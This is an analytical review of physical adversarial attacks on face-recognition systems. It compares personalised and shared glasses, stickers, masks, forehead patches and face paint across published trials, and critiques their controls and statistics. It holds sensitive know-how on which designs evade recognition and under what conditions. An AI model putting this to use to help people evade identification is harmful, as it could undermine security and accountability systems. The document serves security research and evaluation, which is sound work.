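A more direct comparison changes only the number of people who share a pattern. In *FACESEC*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) made this comparison for glasses, for stickers on the cheeks and forehead that covered about 20% of the picture, and for face masks printed with a coarse grid of 16 by 8 colours. They attacked five recognition networks with white-box access: VGGFace, FaceNet and versions of ArcFace with 18, 50 and 101 layers. They tested each network both as a closed-set classifier of 100 people and as a system that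 compares embeddings, with a similarity threshold that lets through one false match in a thousand.

The test set had one photograph each of 100 people. Tong and colleagues divided it into groups of *N* and computed one pattern per group. With *N* = 1 the pattern is personalised. For larger groups they solved

$$\max_{r}\ \min_{i=1,\dots,N}\ \ell(x_i+r,\,y_i)$$

where $\ell$ is the classifier's loss on person $i$ (for the other systems, the distance between the embeddings of her disguised and her enrolled photograph). At each step the computer improves the pattern for whichever member of the group it currently fools least. The table gives the percentage of the 100 people who dodged recognition when 1, 5, 10 and 20 people shared a pattern.

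| Accessory | Network | Closed-set classifier (1 / 5 / 10 / 20) | Comparison of embeddings (1 / 5 / 10 / 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | VGGFace | 99 / 91 / 52 / 23 | 100 / 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Glasses | FaceNet | 100 / 100 / 100 / 62 | 100 / 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Glasses | ArcFace, 18 layers | 100 / 96 / 44 / 8 | 99 / 86 / 70 / 67 |
| Glasses | ArcFace, 50 layers | 99 / 81 / 38 / 7 | 99 / 78 / 67 / 62 |
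| Glasses | ArcFace, 101 layers | 98 / 71 / 19 / 2 | 100 / 85 / 73 / 65 |
| Stickers | VGGFace | 98 / 66 / 34 / 9 | 100 / 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Stickers | FaceNet | 100 / 100 / 98 / 61 | 100 / 100 / 99 / 90 |
| Stickers | ArcFace, 18 layers | 100 / 56 / 9 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 100 / 99 |
| Stickers | ArcFace, 50 layers | 91 / 28 / 6 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 100 / 0 |
| Stickers | ArcFace, 101 layers | 93 / 15 / 3 / 0 | 99 / 98 / 97 / 97 |
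| Mask | VGGFace | 100 / 100 / 88 / 56 | 100 / 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Mask | FaceNet | 100 / 100 / 100 / 91 | 100 / 100 / 99 / 98 |
| Mask | ArcFace, 18 layers | 99 / 92 / 90 / 67 | 98 / 98 / 93 / 92 |
| Mask | ArcFace, 50 layers | 99 / 98 / 81 / 72 | 99 / 99 / 99 / 94 |
| Mask | ArcFace, 101 layers | 99 / 92 / 90 / 67 | 100 / 100 / 100 / 100 |

Two entries look like errors. Shared stickers reportedly fell from 100% to 0% against the 50-layer ArcFace when the group grew from 10 to 20, although the other two ArcFace versions stayed at 97% or more. The mask results for the 18-layer and 101-layer classifiers are identical in all four columns, which may be a copying mistake.

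Against classifiers, glasses were much less effective when one pair was made for many people. A personalised pair worked on at least 98% of people, but one pair for 20 people worked on 2% to 23% of them, except against FaceNet. Shared masks did much better, working on 56% or more at the same group size. Masks give the designer a larger area to work with, and Wei and colleagues say researchers moved on to larger patches and stickers because eyeglass frames have a small area.

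Sharing one pattern among many wearers weakened the attack much less against systems that compare embeddings than against classifiers. One pair of glasses made for 20 people still worked for 62% to 67% of them against the ArcFace versions and for all of them against the two older networks. A classifier can keep naming the wearer correctly even when the probability of her name has dropped a long way, although it has 99 wrong names to choose from. For the embedding systems, Tong and colleagues set the similarity threshold high enough to make false matches rare, which makes dodging easier.

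The slow decline for glasses against ArcFace also fits the idea that different people share some vulnerable directions. If the directions were unrelated, going from five wearers to 20 would halve the effect on each score. The success rates fell only from 78–86% to 62–67%. This is weak evidence, because a success rate also depends on how far the scores started from the threshold.

I would be more careful with the stickers.

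Tong and colleagues give no results for blank stickers, plain glasses or unprinted masks, so nobody can tell how much of the success comes from the pattern and how much from covering the face. Shared stickers fooled the ArcFace classifiers on 0% of people, so covering a fifth of the picture did not confuse those classifiers by itself. There is no comparable check for the masks or for systems that compare embeddings.

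The objective may also understate how well a shared pattern can work. In the invented example with four wearers, it selects the pattern (0.45, 0.89), which leaves wearers 1 and 4 both at 0.48 and still recognisable. The pattern (0, 1) would let three of the four evade recognition, but the objective rules it out because that pattern does nothing for wearer 1. When no pattern can work for the whole group, trying to help the hardest case can reduce the number of wearers who evade recognition.

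A bias in the other direction probably matters more to a buyer. Tong and colleagues tested every shared pattern on the same photographs they used to compute it, even for the groups of 20. The 62% to 67% for shared glasses against ArcFace therefore applies only to people whose photographs were used in the design, and the glasses would probably work less well for anyone else.

In their 2024 survey, Wang and colleagues write that the 2016 glasses were not effective against state-of-the-art models, citing *AdvHat*. As a general statement, that doesn't fit Tong and colleagues' results. Their personalised glasses achieved 99% to 100% dodging against all three ArcFace embedding systems, though these tests were done in software and with full knowledge of the model.

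Impersonation was harder. Personalised glasses made the classifiers identify the wearer as a chosen other person in 95% of cases for VGGFace and 99% for FaceNet, but in only 89%, 67% and 58% for ArcFace with 18, 50 and 101 layers respectively. The near-perfect impersonation rates of 2016 and 2019 were therefore partly due to the networks used at the time. Tong and colleagues did not attempt impersonation with shared patterns and called it an open problem.

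### Newer tests on embedding models

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) offer a partial answer to that problem in *SAP-DIFF*. They use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to design a face mask that makes one person match another. The design starts as a blend of the two faces, and the computer then steers it away from the wearer's features and towards the target's. The first column below shows the success rates they report on 500 pairs of people from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of photographs. They also pasted some of the finished masks onto 500 other faces to see whether these would match the target too.

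| Model | Mask on the person it was made for | Mask reused on other people |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 98.0% | 73.0% |
| CosFace | 93.2% | 85.6% |
| FaceNet | 95.0% | 99.2% |

The reused masks were personalised patterns, computed without using a large group of wearers, yet they also worked on other people. Apparently a mask that carries enough of the target's features can override many different faces. Dodging glasses don't need this kind of generality. The result suggests that universal impersonation of one fixed target may be easier than Tong and colleagues' remark implies, at least with something as large as a mask.

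Oddly, the masks in the FaceNet row worked better on strangers than on their intended wearers. The most likely explanation is that the columns measure different things. The first is an average across 500 separately made masks, including failures, while the second tests a smaller selection of masks on many faces, so a few good ones could raise the rate. *SAP-DIFF* beats five other computed attacks, but the comparison lacks a simple control, such as a mask printed with an ordinary photograph of the target's mouth and chin, which might already achieve part of the effect.

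The attack is also probably less black-box than the paper claims. Wang and colleagues say they need only the embeddings the model returns, and they count an average of 25 queries per successful mask against ArcFace. But the printed algorithm follows the gradient of a loss that contains the target model's own embedding, and calculating that gradient normally requires the model's parameters. It is therefore safer to read the percentages as white-box results.

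Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, build a universal forehead patch for dodging without using gradients or seeing inside the model. They add blurred grey spots one after another, guided only by how far an ArcFace model's similarity scores fall. This takes about 10,000 queries, and they report high success in both digital and physical tests.

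All these models are fairly old. FaceNet, CosFace and ArcFace date from 2015 to 2019, and the 2024 survey by Wang and colleagues observes that research on worn attacks tends to lag behind and focus on classic models. *FACESEC* remains the most detailed comparison of personalised and shared patterns for glasses, and the newest network it tests is ArcFace.

### What software leaves out

A digital test is best read as an upper limit on how well a physical attack would work. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues reasoned that an attacker who fails when she controls every pixel of her glasses will also struggle with printed ones. Tong and colleagues similarly argue that a system should withstand a physical attack at least as well as a digital one, because the digital attack has fewer constraints.

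How far a printed accessory falls below the limit depends on what is lost in printing and photographing it. Besides the printer, the camera and the viewing conditions, Wang and colleagues point to the material, such as paper or silk, and how well it holds the ink. Tong and colleagues chose their coarse colour grid because cloth can't carry fine detail, but they never printed a mask.

Differences in fit also complicate these tests. *FACESEC* confines each accessory to a fixed region of an aligned, frontal photograph, but real glasses sit differently on different faces. *RobFR* (2020), a large benchmark of attacks on face recognition, concentrates on faint changes to the whole picture instead of patches, because a patch's effect varies with its position, shape and size on each face. This variation makes it hard to guarantee a fair comparison over many people.

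These losses may not affect both approaches equally. A personalised pattern can push its wearer's score far below the threshold, while a shared one probably leaves more people only just below it, where a slight shift of the frames or a change of light is enough to make them recognisable again. The success rates in these tests do not show how far below the threshold each score fell.

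## Trials with glasses and stickers made for one wearer

Physical trials are slow because researchers have to print each pattern and someone has to wear it in front of a camera. Most trials of personalised accessories have between two and ten wearers, often the researchers themselves.

### Three researchers in a windowless room

In 2016 Sharif and colleagues tested their glasses on three of the paper's authors, Mahmood Sharif, Sruti Bhagavatula and Lujo Bauer. Each stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and changed pose slightly between photographs. The team used photographs from the first session, taken with bare faces, to compute the patterns. Each wearer then had four sessions with printed glasses, one for each combination of goal and closed-set classifier, with 30 to 50 photographs per session.

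Both classifiers had correctly identified all three people in every photograph of their bare faces. The table gives the share of photographs in which the glasses worked. In the last column, an impersonation counts only if the classifier also gave the target a probability above 0.85 for the smaller classifier or 0.90 for the larger.

| Wearer | Classifier | Dodging | Impersonation target | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
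|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bauer | 10 people | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| Bhagavatula | 10 people | 97% | Sharif | 88% | 75% |
| Sharif | 10 people | 80% (larger frames) | Clive Owen | 16% (larger frames) | 0% |
| Bauer | 143 people | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| Bhagavatula | 143 people | 100% | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
| Sharif | 143 people | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

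Sharif's 80% result came only with larger frames, which covered 10% of the face image instead of 6% and were more conspicuous. When he wore frames of the normal size, the smaller classifier recognised him in every photograph. The researchers suspect that the classifier had come to associate any glasses with him, because he was the only one of its ten people who wore glasses in the training photographs.

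The trial had no session with plain frames, but his failure at least shows that colourful frames alone were not enough to confuse the smaller classifier. Plain glasses are also unlikely to explain why the other two wearers dodged recognition almost every time, since ordinary designs fooled comparable classifiers only 8% to 27% of the time in the later digital tests, even before retraining.

Success at impersonation depended heavily on the target. The two results of 16% each correspond to about five or six photographs. Sharif and colleagues suggest that this rate might be enough against an access system that allows unlimited attempts. That would only be true of a system without a threshold, because neither wearer succeeded in any photograph when a threshold was applied.

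### The same wearers with moving heads

For the 2019 article, the same three people wore glasses from the new generator and moved their heads up and down, from side to side and in a circle. The researchers filmed them at a fixed distance under a ceiling light and kept every third frame, which gave about 75 frames per attack. They repeated the trial with glasses computed by the 2016 method. The table shows the percentage of frames in which each classifier failed to recognise the wearer.

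| Wearer | Glasses | VGG, 10 people | VGG, 143 people | OpenFace, 10 people | OpenFace, 143 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif | 2019 method | 100 | 98 | 81 | 100 |
| Sharif | 2016 method | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| Bauer | 2019 method | 97 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Bauer | 2016 method | 98 | 87 | 100 | 97 |
| Bhagavatula | 2019 method | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bhagavatula | 2016 method | 100 | 82 | 100 | 99 |

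Sharif and colleagues report average dodging rates of 97% for the new glasses and 67% for the old ones. Nearly all of this difference comes from Sharif's own trials. For the other two wearers, the new glasses averaged 99% and the old ones 95%. Their significance test (p = 0.03) treats the twelve combinations of wearer and classifier as independent pairs, although each wearer accounts for four of them.

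Sharif had also been the hard case in 2016, but normal frames still hid him completely from the 143-person classifier. In 2019 the same method failed every time against a classifier of the same type and size. The retraining on pictures with glasses, the larger head movements, or both may be responsible. The 2016 explanation is probably incomplete, because the retraining gave everybody glasses and should have weakened any special link between glasses and his name. His zero success rates also serve as an unplanned control, showing that the classifiers could recognise him behind patterned glasses when the pattern was ineffective.

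The number of frames makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Neighbouring frames of a video show almost the same face in the same light, so 75 frames count for far fewer than 75 independent trials. The twelve dodging videos with the new glasses contain roughly 900 frames but only three faces. Even if a method works for three out of three people picked at random, it could still plausibly fail for more than half of the population (the 95% lower limit on its success rate is about 37%). These three people weren't picked at random, since they had designed the glasses and knew how to wear them.

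The impersonation results call for more caution because when a first attempt failed, Sharif and colleagues drew another target at random and tried again, up to four targets in all. They give the average success rate as 68% in one place and 70% in another, and the individual results average 68% of frames. They attribute most of the failures to patterns with extreme colours that the printer couldn't reproduce.

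The researchers tried 22 targets, abandoned ten and reported results for the other twelve. Counting the abandoned ones as zero would lower the average to about 37%. The researchers counted one of the twelve as a success although the classifier took Bhagavatula for Daniel Radcliffe in only 3% of frames. In four of the twelve, no frame exceeded the confidence threshold they had set for the classifier.

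The reported average for impersonation with the 2016 method is 31%. The published results list one target for each wearer and classifier, so the older method was apparently tried only on targets that had already worked for the newer one. This favours the newer method.

### Head angle and light

To separate the effects of angle and light, Sharif and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the images from their physical trials. Against the VGG classifiers, each degree that the wearer looked up, down or to the side multiplied the odds of success by 0.94. At 10 degrees, the odds were about 0.53 times those for a wearer facing the camera.

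Head movement lowers the success rate most for glasses that were only moderately effective to begin with. Glasses that fool the classifier in 97% of frontal frames (odds of about 32 to 1) still succeed in over 94% after a turn of 10 degrees (about 17 to 1). The same proportional drop in odds would reduce the success rate of glasses that work in half of the frontal frames to about 35%.

Head movements affected attacks on OpenFace differently. Looking 10 degrees up or down about tripled the odds of success, while each degree of tilt towards a shoulder cut them almost in half. A wearer who doesn't know which network the camera uses therefore can't know which movements to avoid.

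The head movements were probably small. In the test videos, the wearers repeated the movements from the photographs used in the computation, which covered an average range of 13 degrees vertically and 17 degrees horizontally, with 4 degrees of tilt. According to Sharif and colleagues, the head angles in two random photographs from a celebrity collection differ by a similar amount on average. The trial provides no evidence about much steeper angles, such as the view from a camera mounted high on a wall.

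The researchers tested lighting separately, with the wearers holding still. They placed a lamp 45 degrees to the wearer's left and set it to five levels between about 110 and 850 lux, roughly from a dim corridor to a bright shop. They computed new patterns for the glasses from photographs taken at all five levels. Dodging succeeded in 96% of frames on average and impersonation in 61%, not far below the results with moving heads.

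Taking the light into account during the computation seems to have been essential. Sharif repeated his dodging attempts with glasses computed without the lighting model, and his average success rate over the four classifiers dropped from 88% to 40%. The drop is large, but it comes from one wearer, the one who had been hardest to hide, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The researchers also tried the 2016 method under changing light, but they report only that it did poorly in informal tests.

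### Stickers and larger glasses against ArcFace

The classifiers in these trials were trained to recognize at most 143 people. Later researchers tested attacks on ArcFace, which compares embeddings, and most reported similarity scores instead of success rates.

Komkov and Petiushko had ten people, four female and six male, aged 5 to 36, wear the hat sticker from *AdvHat*. They made each sticker from three photographs of its wearer and tested it on a fourth, taken from the front in even light. The score against the wearer's reference photograph dropped by more than 0.5 for eight of the ten. The other two were children under ten, whose scores started lower.

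After the drop, nine of the ten wearers scored 0.2 or less. The loosest threshold the researchers consider for this model is 0.328, so these nine dodged recognition at every threshold they consider, at least in one photograph each. With only ten people tested, the success rate in the wider population could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

This trial had a better control than the glasses trials. Komkov and Petiushko measured the drop relative to a photograph of the same person in the same hat without the sticker. The sticker sat on the hat and covered no extra skin, so the drop must come from its printed pattern, or at least from the presence of a coloured rectangle.

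Four of the wearers then reused their stickers in eleven other conditions, eight with different head positions and three with different lighting. Their scores rose but stayed below those with the plain hat. Scores stayed under 0.2 when the head leaned forward. They rose gradually as it tilted back, because less of the sticker was visible. Komkov and Petiushko call this test set "crucially small".

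Pautov, Melnikov and colleagues (2019), in *On adversarial patches*, put grey patterns on glasses, the forehead and the nose, using photographs of two of the authors. They aimed at impersonation. The size of the frames turned out to be crucial, so they chose a very large pair, 16.5 cm wide and 6.4 cm high. For these glasses they report the following average scores:

| Condition | Similarity to the wearer | Similarity to the target |
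|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.65 to 0.70 | below 0.30 |
| Glasses added by software to the photographs used in the computation | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| Glasses added by software to three new photographs | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Printed glasses, five photographs | 0.31 | 0.36 |

The similarity to the target dropped by 0.20 when the software applied the pattern to photographs that had not been used to compute it, and by another 0.09 when the wearer put on the printed version. These numbers are rough because there were so few photographs, but they suggest that a digital test on the photographs used to design the pattern can be very misleading, even before anything is printed.

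With the printed glasses, the wearer resembled the target slightly more than himself. A system that always returns the most similar person would therefore identify him as the target. A system with a similarity threshold of 0.40 would match him to neither, so the attack would work for dodging but not for impersonation. The forehead patch gave similar results (0.32 and 0.39). Pautov and colleagues could not get the nose patch to work in the physical test, even after enlarging it.

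### Whether the early glasses fool ArcFace

Researchers have repeatedly claimed that the original glasses don't work on modern systems. Zheng and colleagues write that attacks with glasses fail against current models such as ArcFace, and they credit *AdvHat* with verifying this. Wang and colleagues cite *AdvHat* for a similar claim.

The 2019 version of *AdvHat* does not test any glasses, so its criticisms of the earlier work do not show that the glasses fail against ArcFace. Komkov and Petiushko object that the earlier work used models from the previous generation, that the frames were awkward to cut out of paper, and that the shooting conditions were fixed. The last objection is not quite fair to the 2019 article on glasses, whose trials included moving heads and an adjustable lamp.

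The original trials also don't show whether the old printed glasses would fool ArcFace. ArcFace came out in 2018, two years after the first glasses, and the 2019 article tested only VGG and OpenFace classifiers.

Pautov and colleagues printed a newly computed pair of glasses that lowered the wearer's score from at least 0.65 to 0.31, in line with the digital results of Tong and colleagues. Glasses can hide a wearer from ArcFace when the designer computes them for that model, but the physical evidence is limited to five photographs of an unusually large pair.

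### Ten wearers and a camera on a rail

Zheng and colleagues carried out a much more systematic trial, with ten people and 5,880 images. Each wearer sat 50 cm from the camera with a printed 13 by 5.8 cm sticker on the forehead. The wearer kept still while the camera moved along a cross-shaped rail, so it filmed every sticker from the same angles, up to 5 degrees to either side and 2 degrees up or down. The researchers filmed at three light levels and with four expressions. They also used the *AdvHat* method to compute stickers for the same ten people.

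The table shows the average scores with a neutral face in normal light, and how many of the ten wearers would have succeeded at a threshold of 0.40, based on their average scores. The threshold is illustrative because the researchers avoided choosing one.

| Sticker | Score against own photograph | Wearers who dodge at 0.40 | Score against target | Wearers who impersonate at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
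| None | 0.92 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| *AdvHat* method | 0.38 | 7 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Method by Zheng and colleagues | 0.31 | 9 | 0.30 | 2 |

Dodging again worked for most people and impersonation for very few. But the comparison is with a bare face, so covering the forehead could explain some of the drop from 0.92. The rise in similarity to a chosen target is better evidence that the pattern itself had an effect, because there is no particular reason to expect a blank sticker to make someone look like a specific other person.

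The *AdvHat* stickers did worse in the repeat than in the original trial. Nine of ten wearers scored 0.2 or less in Komkov and Petiushko's trial, whereas scores in the repeat ranged from 0.28 to 0.60. The moving camera may explain part of the gap. The hat probably explains some too, since wearers in the original trial pulled it down to their eyes, which would lower the score even without the sticker.

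Light made little difference in this trial. For three wearers whom Zheng and colleagues examined more closely, scores with the same type of sticker varied by no more than 0.09 between dark, normal and bright conditions. Expressions mattered more. One wearer scored 0.47 with a sad face and 0.65 with an open mouth, which would be high enough to be recognised under many thresholds. Computing the stickers with different expressions and simulated lighting lowered this wearer's open-mouth score to 0.54, still above 0.40.

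Some of the dodging scores reported by Zheng and colleagues are inconsistent. Wearers 4, 7 and 9 score 0.25, 0.31 and 0.28 in the main comparison, but 0.50, 0.44 and 0.50 in the tests of light and expression, with the same version of the method, a neutral face and normal light. At a threshold of 0.40, all three would have dodged recognition in one set of results and failed in the other. Zheng and colleagues don't explain the difference. If the wearer numbers refer to the same people in both sets, a new print or a new session can affect the score more than the choice of method, which improved the average by only 0.07.

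The evidence for their easy-first training schedule has a similar problem. On a measure where lower is better, a simpler version without the schedule scored 0.22, 0.32 and 0.16 for three wearers, while the version with it scored 0.27, 0.33 and 0.20 for the same numbered wearers in the main comparison. The results for printed stickers therefore don't clearly show that the schedule helped. Zheng and colleagues call current attack performance "far from satisfactory", even for stickers that are not designed to look inconspicuous.

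### Glasses and ink for near-infrared cameras

Some access-control and surveillance cameras work in the dark by recording near-infrared light, which is just outside the range of human vision. Researchers had reason to think that face recognition would be harder to fool with these images, because they vary less with the surrounding light. They also have one channel instead of three colour channels, which leaves an attacker fewer values to change.

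In *Accessorize in the Dark* (2023), Cohen and Sharif tested greyscale glasses that covered 8% of the face image. They had full knowledge of the models they attacked, which compare an infrared picture of the wearer with ordinary photographs in a gallery and return the most similar person. Dodging succeeded in 98% of physical attempts on average and impersonation in 78%. Against a model that its developers had trained to cope with partly covered faces, dodging still succeeded in 97% of attempts, but impersonation dropped to 37%.

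These figures are about as high as those for visible light, so near-infrared cameras offer no obvious protection against a designer who knows the model. The test was lenient, though, because an attack succeeded whenever someone else in the gallery scored higher than the wearer, as with a closed-set classifier. The results can't be compared directly with the scores from the ArcFace trials, where success depends on a threshold.

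A different team, Xie, Wen and colleagues (2025), later compared the infrared glasses with a newer attack in *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*. The newer attack replaces the glasses with patches of transparent ink on the wearer's skin. The ink absorbs infrared light, so the patches look dark to the camera but are practically invisible to people. A search program chose the shape and position of the patches using only the names and scores that the face recognition model returned.

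Xie and colleagues report an average physical success rate of 82% for the ink, compared with 64% for the method by Cohen and Sharif, and say that the ink kept working across different head positions. The 64% is well below the rates that Cohen and Sharif measured for dodging and impersonation, but the earlier results were not necessarily too optimistic. Xie and colleagues were interested in attackers without inside knowledge, and their software tests included glasses computed on one model and used against another. An attack that needs the model's internals is at a disadvantage under those conditions.

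## Trials with masks, patches and make-up meant for any wearer

Nobody seems to have published a trial of universal glasses on people. Sharif and colleagues tested their 2019 universal designs only in software because a physical trial would have needed too many volunteers. Wei and colleagues describe no physical trial of universal glasses in their 2026 survey. The physical evidence on universal patterns comes from tests of a cloth face mask, a forehead patch and face paint.

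### Thirty people in a corridor

Zolfi and colleagues had 30 people wear a mask they had computed from photographs of 100 others. During the design, their software used facial landmarks to place the mask on each training face, then projected face and mask onto a common flat map. There it shifted and rotated the mask slightly, varied its brightness and contrast, and added noise, before converting the result back into an ordinary picture. Zolfi and colleagues saw no need to simulate creases in the cloth, as designers of adversarial T-shirts do, because a mask keeps its shape on the face.

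The first tests of the mask were in software, on 200 people from each of three photograph collections. None of these people had been used in the design. The average similarity between a bare face and the same person's reference was about 0.7. With the mask it fell to about 0.1 in the collection that had supplied the training photographs, and to 0.13 and 0.11 in the other two. A mask computed only from men's photographs lowered women's similarity to 0.10, and one computed only from women's photographs lowered men's to 0.15.

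Masks tailored to each person lowered the average by only about another 0.1. The typical wearer of the universal mask was already well below the 0.38 threshold the researchers later used, and so had little to gain from a tailored one. This finding applies to averages and to a designer who knows the model. Zolfi and colleagues never printed the tailored masks, so they compared the two types only in software.

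For the physical trial, the researchers recruited 15 men and 15 women, who walked along a corridor past a surveillance camera seven times, each time with a different mask or none. The system used the same 100-layer ArcFace model the researchers had used to compute the mask. They chose the threshold of 0.38 because it let through 1% of false matches. To avoid false alarms, the system counted a person as identified only if it recognised them in at least seven frames out of ten. It had two reference photographs of each participant and two copies with an ordinary mask drawn on. The masked copies made the participants harder to hide.

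| Worn in the corridor | Frames in which the system recognised the participant |
|---|---|
| No mask | 74.8% |
| Mask with random colours | 54.8% |
| Blue disposable mask | 53.0% |
| Mask showing the lower half of a man's face | 30.9% |
| Mask showing the lower half of a woman's face | 28.4% |
| Adversarial mask, fabric | 5.7% |
| Adversarial mask, paper | 4.6% |

These percentages leave out frames in which the software found no face. By the seven-in-ten rule, the system identified one of the 30 people when they wore the fabric mask and at least 25 of the 30 in every control mask. Despite the small sample, the mask would probably hide more than 80% of similar people from this model (the 95% interval runs from about 83% to nearly 100%).

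This trial had better controls than any of the trials with glasses. A mask printed in random colours reduced recognition no more than a plain blue one, so a colourful print is not enough. The researchers also used software to draw a blue mask over the adversarial fabric mask in the videos. Recognition rose from 5.7% to 57.3% of frames, about the rate for a real blue mask. Nothing else in the videos had changed, so the difference must come from the printed pattern.

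The masks printed with half a face hid their wearers in about 70% of frames, but the system still identified at least 25 of the 30 people, so a count of frames can be misleading. The recognised frames presumably came in runs, for instance when someone was close to the camera.

Zolfi and colleagues give no results for individual wearers, but their totals imply some variation. If everyone appeared in the same number of frames, the one identified person can account for at most 3.3 of the 5.7 percentage points, so the system must also have recognised some of the other 29 in scattered frames. A system that raises an alarm at the first match would therefore have caught more than one person wearing the adversarial mask.

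The researchers also ran the recorded faces through models that had not been used to design the mask and report a similar effect. All these models are ResNets of different depths, trained with three related methods, so this was a fairly easy test of transfer. In software, the mask computed for the 100-layer ArcFace gave average scores of 0.17 and 0.18 on the 50- and 34-layer versions, but 0.28 on the 18-layer version. A mask computed for MagFace, a later relative of ArcFace, scored 0.07 on its own model and 0.26 on ArcFace.

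The difference between paper and fabric was small, although the fabric printer reproduced the colours less accurately. Wei and colleagues list washability and wear among the properties that researchers have yet to evaluate, and both matter for a cloth mask used every day.

### A grey patch for the forehead

Kaznacheev and colleagues call their forehead patch GaP. The search starts with a blank rectangle. At each step, the program tries 32 random blurred spots, mirrored to keep the patch symmetrical, and keeps the one that lowers the ArcFace similarity scores most. It occasionally restarts from a blank patch but saves the best one so far. The article gives the total as about 10,000 queries in one place and 20,000 in another.

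The article describes the patch as universal but doesn't make clear how many people's photographs were used to design it. The published formula uses two photographs of one person, while a separate experiment on the number of queries used random groups of 100 people. If the final patch came from a single person's photographs, it is a personalised pattern that happens to work on others, like the reused *SAP-DIFF* masks. The article also doesn't state whether the design data included any of the people in the digital tests.

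Those tests included two controls, a plain rectangle (grey according to the results, random noise according to the text) and a piece of another person's forehead. The table gives the percentage of image pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild whose similarity fell below the model's threshold.

| Patch on the forehead | ArcFace | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
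| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| GaP | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, GaP succeeded on 69.0% of pairs against ArcFace and 86.9% against FaceNet.

The controls support the ArcFace result, because covering the forehead had almost no effect on that model and the pattern had a large one. The evidence for transfer to FaceNet is weaker. Kaznacheev and colleagues computed the patch without using FaceNet, yet it fooled FaceNet 86.4% of the time, more often than it fooled the model they did use. But a patch showing part of someone else's forehead already fooled FaceNet 68.2% of the time. Three variants of the method, with colour, without symmetry and without restarts, succeeded 58.2%, 68.5% and 68.7% of the time, so none clearly did better than that control. Much of the apparent transfer may therefore come from FaceNet's weakness to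 almost anything textured on the forehead.

Ten people then wore the printed patch. Each walked towards the camera, moving their head by up to 15 degrees, in one-minute videos filmed indoors and in daylight. The system searched for each face in one of the two photograph collections, to which the researchers had added ten pictures of each participant. ArcFace misidentified the wearer in 63% to 72% of frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%.

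These physical rates aren't comparable with the digital ones. The article doesn't define misidentification exactly, but in its examples a frame counts as a success when some stranger's photograph resembles the wearer more than her own photographs do. By that criterion, a larger collection makes the attack easier because it contains more strangers who could be the closest match. The rates were higher with CelebA, which has about 200,000 pictures, than with Labeled Faces in the Wild, which has about 13,000.

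Kaznacheev and colleagues report no videos of the same people with a bare forehead or a plain patch, which is a more serious problem because FaceNet might have misidentified many of them anyway. They also write in their discussion of limitations that the trial took place indoors, although they report outdoor results.

The article gives margins of about one to four percentage points for its results but doesn't explain whether these describe differences between people, so it is hard to tell how much success varied from one wearer to another. In the ArcFace test, the wearer was still exposed in roughly a third of frames, about the same share as with the half-face masks in the corridor. Those masks failed to hide most of their wearers from a system that checked for repeated matches.

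### Stripes and chevrons in face paint

The newest trial uses face paint instead of an accessory. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, looked for a single design that anyone could copy onto their face without sending a photograph to a designer. They limited the search to stripes and chevrons, which left only the colours, angle and width to choose. They adjusted these by gradient descent on public photographs of 1,680 people, to make each painted face as unlike the person's other pictures as possible.

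Having so few choices makes the design somewhat less effective but more tolerant of clumsy painting. When the researchers slightly varied the colours, angle and width, most models' accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

The researchers computed designs for four models, kept those that most impaired recognition across several of them, and used an image generator to show how the best would look on real skin. They then painted three designs, one of them a random pattern used as a control, on 20 volunteers with water-based paint and paint sticks. Each design took five to ten minutes to paint. The volunteers had African, European, and South and East Asian backgrounds, and their photographs had not been used to create the designs. The researchers took 1,120 photographs in five poses and at two distances, photographing each person on a single day in consistent light. The table shows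 how often ten models correctly recognised the volunteers.

| Model | No paint | Random pattern | Computed chevrons | Computed stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% | 62.3% |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 98.6% | 90.0% | 55.3% | 62.1% |
| IResNet-50, trained on synthetic faces (SFace) | 98.9% | 90.2% | 68.0% | 67.7% |
| IResNet-50, trained on synthetic faces (IDiff-Face) | 98.6% | 90.7% | 78.7% | 77.6% |
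| IResNet-50, trained on real faces | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% | 82.9% |
| TransFace | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% | 91.2% |
| SwinFace | 99.7% | 98.5% | 94.1% | 96.8% |
| EdgeFace | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.9% |
| IResNet-100 | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| IResNet-18 | 100% | 99.0% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| Average | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% | 82.8% |

The computed designs clearly reduced recognition more than random paint did, but on average the models still recognised a painted face about four times in five. Half of the models recognised more than 90% of the faces with chevrons. The three models built on transformers, a newer type of network, were all among the harder ones to fool.

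The model used to compute a design mattered surprisingly little. Borsukiewicz and colleagues computed the chevrons for TransFace, which still recognised 90.7% of the painted faces. The two older FaceNet models, which were not used to compute the design, recognised only about half. Knowing that a camera runs an old model would help a wearer more than having a design made for a new one.

In the simulation with generated images, the same chevrons had reduced average accuracy to 26%, compared with 80% on real people. The researchers argue that the simulation still ranks designs and models in roughly the right order. This is doubtful for models, because IResNet-100 and IResNet-18 were among the easier ones to fool in the simulation but the two hardest to fool on real people. IResNet-100 recognised 12% of the simulated faces with chevrons and 95% of the real ones, and IResNet-18 recognised 17%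 and 97%.

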